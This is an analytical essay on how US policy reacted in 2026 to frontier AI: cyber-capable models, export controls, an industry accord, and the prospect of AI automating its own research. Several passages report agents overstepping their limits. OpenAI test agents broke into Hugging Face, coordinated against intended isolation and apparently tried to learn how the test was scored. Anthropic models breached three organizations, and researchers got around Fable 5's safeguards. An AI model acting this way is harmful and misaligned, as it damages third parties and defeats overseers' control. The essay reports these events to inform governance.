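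The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A company can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorizes a licensing requirement.

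Other sections, on defense, set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate fixes for software flaws, direct agencies to protect their own computers, and direct the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order never mentions Mythos, but the only testing it calls for is of AI's hacking ability.

The executive order provides no new money and depends entirely on funds that Congress has provided. The budget office had 30 days to find out whether existing grants could support AI tools that detect software flaws. The order also tells the government to recruit more security specialists through its Tech Force program. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the program, launched the previous December, had taken on ten people so far.

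### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had believed no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind.

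Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using either model. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a license to export sensitive technology. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner access inside the United States can also count as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

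Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. On this account, the government withdrew a product from the market over an ability that anyone could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's because the government had described its evidence to the company only verbally.

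The administration seemed to want to end the dispute quickly. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that it hoped to see Fable back on sale "as soon as possible." Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of American security and infrastructure organizations use Mythos 5 again. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time.

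The episode lasted 18 days, but it showed how much power existing law gives the executive. The government needed only a single letter, and no vote in Congress, to stop the sale of a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In a letter to the commerce secretary dated 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) said the order appeared to be a significant new application of export controls to AI.

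### Whether Mythos changed the administration's mind

Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, argues that Mythos changed AI governance. He quotes an acquaintance from the national security world who told him, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Before April, he writes, the administration firmly favored innovation, and companies could train, test and release their models freely. After Mythos, an "ad hoc licensing regime" took shape. On paper, companies may still release what they like, but in practice they have to satisfy standards that officials develop in secret. Rinehart points to Anthropic's promises, made before the controls ended, to look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity.

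That remark can't be literally true. The United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Trump had launched the Genesis Mission five months before Mythos. Anthropic also says it had already worked with the government for nearly two years on testing models before release. Rinehart dislikes the new arrangements, so he has a reason to describe the change as sharp.

The dates still support him. Anthropic said in its 30 June post that it had worked with the government for the past ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, so that work began around 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The administration had spent a year removing rules for AI companies, so it probably would not have written such an order that spring without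 Mythos or a model much like it.

### Rogue agents, an accord and a task force

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR also reported that about 700 had joined the attack, and it thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

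Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that these incidents increased concern about AI, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Dario Amodei's September call for slower development. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and repeatedly called them a hoax, but his administration did respond, though mildly.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred name for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee oversee the monitoring. They also promised to try to prevent their systems from hacking other systems "in unintended ways,"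 which sounds very much like a response to the events of July. The accord seems to have no legal force, and Trump ruled out federal regulation of AI.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's head of technology and the government's head of personnel. It first met on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House set up the group for 120 days, so its term ends in mid-February 2027. It has committees on critical infrastructure, law enforcement, and reporting and response. The reporting and response committee is to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published by the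 conservative site RedState, says the force must also recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI.

The force has no announced enforcement powers of its own. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which means they would use existing laws.

The force met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not get into other systems unexpectedly. By the end of January, the companies are to have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting on their compliance. These dates make the accord more specific, but each company still hires its own auditor, and the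 announcement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Mathematical proofs and encryption

AI also made progress in mathematics that autumn. In September OpenAI said that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. An Anthropic researcher also said that Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In late November, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully checked it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

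In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. OpenAI's October results included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof, but not other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering."

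On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it runs to about 17 million lines. The next day, two organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof, using some programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement and others to check the steps.

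This evidence is unusually strong for a proof that is one day old. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. However, the certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the more general one that Alpöge also claimed. No person fully understands the proof yet, and the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

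The result surprised forecasters. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier they had still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Yet there is no sign that any government treated the proof as a reason to act. Most mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so proving it did not by itself break any code or give any country a weapon. Anthropic was also going public that week, so the timing was easy to dismiss as marketing.

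A less famous discovery had more effect on officials. On 2 December the NSA said that leading AI companies had told it about weaknesses in current encryption systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the agency urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. Anthropic had published theoretical work on encryption that week, but an official said the warning concerned something else. Neither the agency nor the companies revealed what it was. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed only that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal."

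The warning does connect the government's reaction to mathematics. *NSA and Tech Giants Urge Rapid Encryption Upgrades After Undisclosed AI Discoveries* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal offices said AI models had solved open mathematical problems with implications for encryption. The three offices also said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and the White House repeated this the next day. AI gave officials a reason to hurry, but the policy was not new. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* notes that officials already wanted to finish the upgrade by 2031 because they expect quantum computers to break today's encryption.

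### What money and powers exist

| 2026 | Measure | Can it compel AI companies? | New public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve meeting with banks | No | None announced |
| 2 June | Executive order on testing | No | None, only existing funds |
| 12–30 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | None |
| 29 September | White House accord | No | None announced |
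| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | No stated powers | None announced |
| 2 December | NSA warning on encryption | No | None announced |

In eight months, the government used compulsion against an AI company only once, for less than three weeks. It also has softer forms of influence. As Rinehart argues, a company that knows the Commerce Department can stop its sales with a letter may well treat a "voluntary" test as compulsory.

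The lack of money is clearer. Anthropic's offer of $100 million in free usage is larger than any new public sum for these measures, and an Apollo-scale program would cost about $120 billion in its peak year. The government can pay for some of the work from existing budgets, and part of the NSA's spending is secret, so the true figure is not zero. Still, nothing publicly known resembles mobilization. The government mainly wanted to know what companies were building and to be able to stop them.

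### Mythos on the five tests

Mythos seems to have surprised some groups more than others. Bankers had to come to the Treasury at short notice, and AISI found the model well above AISI's own trend. American officials had heard about it from Anthropic before the public did, so any surprise they felt came earlier and in private. The public seems to have been barely surprised, since the Annenberg surveys found that people had heard no more about AI in June than in March.

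The event was concentrated enough in time. The announcement and the bank meeting fell on the same day, and the June order came much sooner after Mythos than the creation of NASA did after Sputnik. Non-experts could understand the basic claim that a machine can break into almost any computer, but they had nothing to see or hear. In this respect Mythos was more like the Soviet missile test of August 1957 than Sputnik. However, AISI could confirm Anthropic's claim, while the CIA could not confirm the Soviet one.

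Officials saw Mythos as a threat to national security but not as a blow to American standing, because no rival state had built it. This helps explain why the government turned to testing and restrictions, rather than spending money to catch up with a rival as it had in 1957. The United States was not behind, and the danger was that criminals or foreign governments would get hold of an American product. Developing AI faster would not solve that problem, though it was a possible answer to the competition from DeepSeek's R1.

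State action followed, and at least the June order probably would not have come when it did without Mythos or something similar. Mythos therefore comes closer to passing the five tests than AlphaGo or DeepSeek did. The shock was real but confined mostly to officials, security specialists and bankers, and it led to oversight instead of mobilization. We can't infer from it how Washington would react if China announced such a model first.

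Several causes are impossible to separate. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which was challenging the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence at the bank meeting showed that the meeting was unrelated to this conflict. The conflict is harder to rule out as a motive for the June export controls, which applied only to Anthropic even though, by its account, competitors' models could do the same things. But OpenAI also came under pressure that summer to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, so the government's concern was not limited to Anthropic.

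By autumn there were more causes. The accord came after the July break-ins, Amodei's appeal and months of growing opposition to data centers, with congressional elections in November. The encryption warning combined AI with an older worry about quantum computers. Even in spring, GPT-5.5 could carry out the same simulated attack as Mythos, so officials would probably have faced the same problem in 2026 if Anthropic had never trained Mythos. But they might have faced it without a company announcing that its own model was too dangerous to sell.

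## Evidence on automated AI research as a source of shock

American officials heard about Claude Mythos before the public did only because Anthropic chose to tell them. A government can manage with voluntary disclosure while AI improves at its usual pace, because a model that a company holds back for a few weeks is not very far ahead of public ones. If AI systems took over AI research, a few weeks might bring as much progress as six months do now.

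### How AI could speed up its own improvement

A laboratory trains a model that can do part of an AI researcher's job, such as writing training code or running experiments. It then uses many copies of that model to develop the next one, which is finished sooner or works better than if people had developed it alone. The new model can do more of the job, and the laboratory uses it to develop the model after that.

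People usually call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they use the term for very different things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a feedback loop from a self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever the output of today's system becomes an input to tomorrow's, which is true of most technologies and has long been true of AI. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems alone make progress speed up, even if their developer adds no people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn against assuming that fully automating AI research would guarantee such an acceleration.

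Progress might not accelerate even if AI research is fully automated, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each doubling of capability lets AI systems do research 60 percent faster, but the next doubling takes 40 percent more work because the easy discoveries are gone. If one doubling takes four months, the next takes three and a half, and the one after that about three. If research instead gets 40 percent faster and the work grows by 60 percent, the doublings take 4, then 4.6, then 5.2 months, so progress slows.

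Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. Even without that, AI can speed up research a good deal as long as companies keep buying chips.

### From faster research to a shock

Faster research could shock a government in three ways. One is that AI progresses faster than officials learn about it. The White House set up its Super Intelligence Force for 120 days. At recent rates, capability doubles once in that time. If it doubled every month, it would grow sixteenfold before the force finished its work, even if companies published everything immediately.

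The internal gap, the difference between the best system a laboratory has and the best one outsiders know about, could also grow. A company that can use its best model to build a better one has a reason not to release it. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, an essay from the week of the Mythos announcement, adds that computing power is scarce. Mythos appeared to cost about five times as much to run as Opus, Anthropic's previous top line, and the company did not have enough spare capacity to offer it to everyone. According to the essay, laboratories may keep future top models largely or entirely for their own use, at first to automate AI research.

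The company might then release the model, an outside tester might publish a result, or a spy might steal the weights. Any of these could reveal the gap to everyone in the same week. A theft could be especially alarming, because Washington might learn at the same moment how capable the model was and that a rival had a copy.

The size of the surprise would depend on how fast capability grows and how late outsiders learn of it. If capability doubles every d months and outsiders learn of a laboratory's abilities L months late, the laboratory's actual capability is 2^(L/d) times the level they know about.

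| Delay in disclosure | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

Suppose the best model that outsiders know about can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two working days. If the laboratory discloses its models six months late and the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, its hidden model can complete tasks of 45 hours, a little over a week's work. If the length doubles every month, the hidden model can complete tasks of 1,024 hours, or about half a year's work. To an outsider who assumed the old pace, the laboratory would seem to have jumped two years ahead.

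Monthly doubling is hypothetical. The middle column is a better guide to Anthropic's position today if its pace was previously close to one doubling every four months and, as METR estimates, has since roughly doubled.

### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic has published the most figures on automated AI research. Its June 2026 paper, *When AI builds itself*, cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software, up from under 10 percent in early 2025.

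By a more direct measure that Anthropic published in September, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year. "Led" means that Claude carried out the work under human supervision. The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

None of these figures measures how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much. This is an example of Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts dominate. The same law may explain why two estimates differ so much. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, whereas METR estimated from test scores that the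 company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast. Both numbers could be right if the 12-fold gain applied to just over half the work and the rest went no faster. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the employees may have guessed too high.

Anthropic's estimates of the overall speed-up were initially lower than METR's. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as large but less than twofold. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document released with Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

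OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

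OpenAI's November data are the best reason to doubt a general acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI published richer data than METR could and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. Many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, so they clearly valued the help. One would expect such heavy use to change the pace only a little if something else, such as the time needed for experiments, held the work back.

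The companies' statements sound less cautious than that result. The Random Archivist reports in *2027*, a personal newsletter, that OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The newsletter also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill." Neither statement includes an estimate of how fast self-improvement would proceed.

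### What outsiders have found

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the help came from AI working alongside researchers, and METR thought fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

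The estimate has weaknesses besides its wide range. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate improvement. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR also relied on Anthropic for access, and it disclosed that one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down.

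METR saw no major obstacle in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it was not confident in its final view. Outsiders can't check the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, tested whether agents could work without human researchers. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are a tiny sample, and newer models have since surpassed both of those tested. Still, the experiment suggests that agents that summer were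 weaker at producing research that experts would accept than at programming.

In September, 22 researchers published a joint warning about the same process. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, says they thought AI could automate most complex research projects that take people months within two years. The forecast extends existing trends and uses Anthropic's 26 percent figure, so it is not independent evidence that those trends will continue. The warning matters more because senior people at competing laboratories agreed that governments should make companies report how far they have automated their research and should be able to station supervisors inside those companies.

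### The warnings of November 2026

METR's report surprised professional AI forecasters. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its members updated their statistical forecasts in August 2026. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI alone. Even the most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

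All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without its automated ones. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods extend recent figures from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations. If METR misread the evidence, much of the forecast loses its support.

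Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who once led safety research at OpenAI, was also worried. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026) reports that he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. He relied on METR's estimate and on the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, though, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new training method requires slow and expensive experiments.

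Other specialists were more restrained. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi thought that a superhuman AI researcher probably would not arrive in 2027 and that some people were overreacting. *Mother Jones* points out that the most alarmed people belong to a small circle, and that recent gains came with enormous increases in spending and computing power that may not continue.

The alarm did spread. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) brought the new forecasts to readers of Defense One, which covers the American military. Later that month Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Sanders's position had not changed, since he had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September.

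The METR report surprised forecasters and affected them within days, but it was far from a Sputnik-like shock. METR published it in the week of the midterm elections, its main finding was a ratio between two rates of improvement, and no one has shown that it caused any new government action.

### Why regular figures may not prepare people

An obvious reply to these worries is that people will get used to automated research, as they have to other advances in AI. Laboratories already publish how much of their work AI does. If that share rises from 26 percent to 40 and then to 60, nobody should be surprised when it reaches 90.

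But the share of work that AI does is a misleading guide to how fast research is moving. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction f of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Starting from a doubling every four months, this gives:

| Share of work automated | Speed of research | Time for capability to double |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 3 months |
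| 50% | 2 times | 2 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 1 month |
| 90% | 10 times | 12 days |
| 99% | 100 times | About 1 day |

This is another threshold effect. Going from 26 to 36 percent would hardly change the pace, but going from 80 to 90 percent would double it. People used to seeing the published figure rise ten points at a time would have no reason to expect the later increases to matter so much more.

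The lower rows greatly overstate the speedup because experiments take time no matter who designs them. If experiments account for a quarter of the time and nothing can shorten them, research can never go more than four times as fast. At that limit, capability would still double every month, and a six-month delay would leave outsiders 64 times behind. Anthropic's 26 percent can't be placed exactly on this scale because it is not clearly a share of working time, and AI also speeds up much of the remaining work.

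People who know an AI product well can also miss its effects. *Import AI 458* (2026) describes how Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, went on paternity leave in November 2025 and returned in late February. He had tried the company's new model, Opus 4.6, at home and knew it was good, but he had not realized that some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and now spent their time managing AI agents that wrote it. A senator who reads an automation figure twice a year will probably miss a good deal more than Clark did.

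### How late outsiders have learned

The normalization argument also depends on the figures being up to date. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic had Mythos for about six weeks before telling the public. The Indian Express lists three later models that Anthropic trained in secret, the first of which finished training in July. The public learned of them from METR's report on 5 November, more than three months after that first model was trained, and still could not use them.

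Information about the pace of research also came late. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement in August with the private version of the same report. The private version estimated a speed-up factor just below two and judged this more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Readers did not learn this until November.

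These delays are too short to create a huge surprise at the current pace, but their causes are likely to persist. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that disclosing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. As automated research improves, developers have more reason to withhold this information and governments have more need for it.

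Laboratories have also taken steps that could shorten the delay. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's to its offices and researchers, and that OpenAI pledged to match its commitment to embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published in late November how its models' perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same measure and suggested using it to pace development. Published perplexity figures could reveal an acceleration before a company releases the model, but only if the company agrees to publish them and the progress shows up in text prediction.

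### When the warning comes too late

If a release or a leak did reveal a large gap, the government might by then be unable to do much about it. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported this as a central worry of the September paper. Zvi speaks of a "point of no return," after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. He thought the world could realistically pass it in 2027, though it probably would not. Passing it need not be visible, so a government might still be debating what to do after it had lost the ability to choose.

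Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA almost ten months after Sputnik. In ten months, AI capability would grow about sixfold if it doubled every four months, and about a thousandfold if it doubled monthly. An agency designed for the systems that caused the alarm would face very different ones by the time it opened. Christiano worries that even officials who see the danger may be unable to stop, because the United States and China are competing and the methods may already have leaked.

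Governments can sometimes move much faster. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market three days after their release. Its order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could disrupt research inside a laboratory. Governments can order work to stop much faster than they can build something, at least while they know where the work is happening, but a rival's data centers are harder to reach.

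There may also be more time to react than the alarming scenarios suggest, because experiments could become the bottleneck or each discovery could make the next one harder. The first public sign of trouble might then come while people still do much of the research. An early but limited failure, such as agents breaking into another company's systems during a test, could alert a government before a laboratory has a very large lead.

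Even if the objection is right, it does not rule out a Sputnik-like shock. The fifth test is met if a state acts when it otherwise would not have, even if the action fails. A government could mobilize at great expense for a contest that was already over. Lateness would prevent a shock in this sense only if the government had lost the power to act at all.

### RAND's plan for not knowing

In 2026, the American research organization RAND published a strategy for preparing before anyone knows which of these situations the country will face. The strategy, called "Freedom of Action" and described in detail in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), recommends spending money now to keep options open, on the grounds that nobody can yet tell which policy toward superintelligence is best. The choice depends on five uncertain questions.

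| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits? | Buy time and build defenses | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist in a stable way? | Building and deploying it makes more sense | Restrain it, or find other ways to protect civilization |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Restraint would require more coercion |
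| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | The United States might act alone, if it could keep the lead | No country can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can governments suppress AI programs at home or abroad? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some developers can press ahead while others hold back |

RAND sets out seven possible strategies. One would leave safety to markets and competition, and another would develop superintelligence jointly with China. A third would halt American development above a set limit and destroy foreign programs if necessary. The most desperate would build isolated settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

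Freedom of Action itself is less dramatic. It calls for investing in AI safety, modernizing the national security agencies, and helping citizens and businesses cope with disruption. Two of its proposals bear directly on a shock from automated research. One is to build the tools and expertise to find out what the most advanced AI systems in the United States and abroad can do, and where the computing power is. This would shorten the delay in the formula for the internal gap. The other is to prepare "break-glass plans" before a crisis so that officials don't have to invent a response during one.

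Keeping options open has its own weakness, because some options expire. An agreement to limit large training runs, for example, is easier to enforce before many countries have the chips and methods. If research accelerates sharply, the answers to the five questions may come only after the useful choices have gone. RAND's approach therefore depends on officials deciding in advance what evidence would be enough, and being willing to act while it is still incomplete.

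It also costs money that Washington has not visibly committed. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles the strategy of relying on markets, and compares it to spending everything on a faster car and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. He helps run an AI company, but the public record of 2026 supports him on spending. His point about brakes is less clear, since the government used export controls as one in June. Seeing ahead is harder, because the reported promises in the White House accord cover monitoring, audits and hacking, but not telling the government how much AI is speeding up a company's research.
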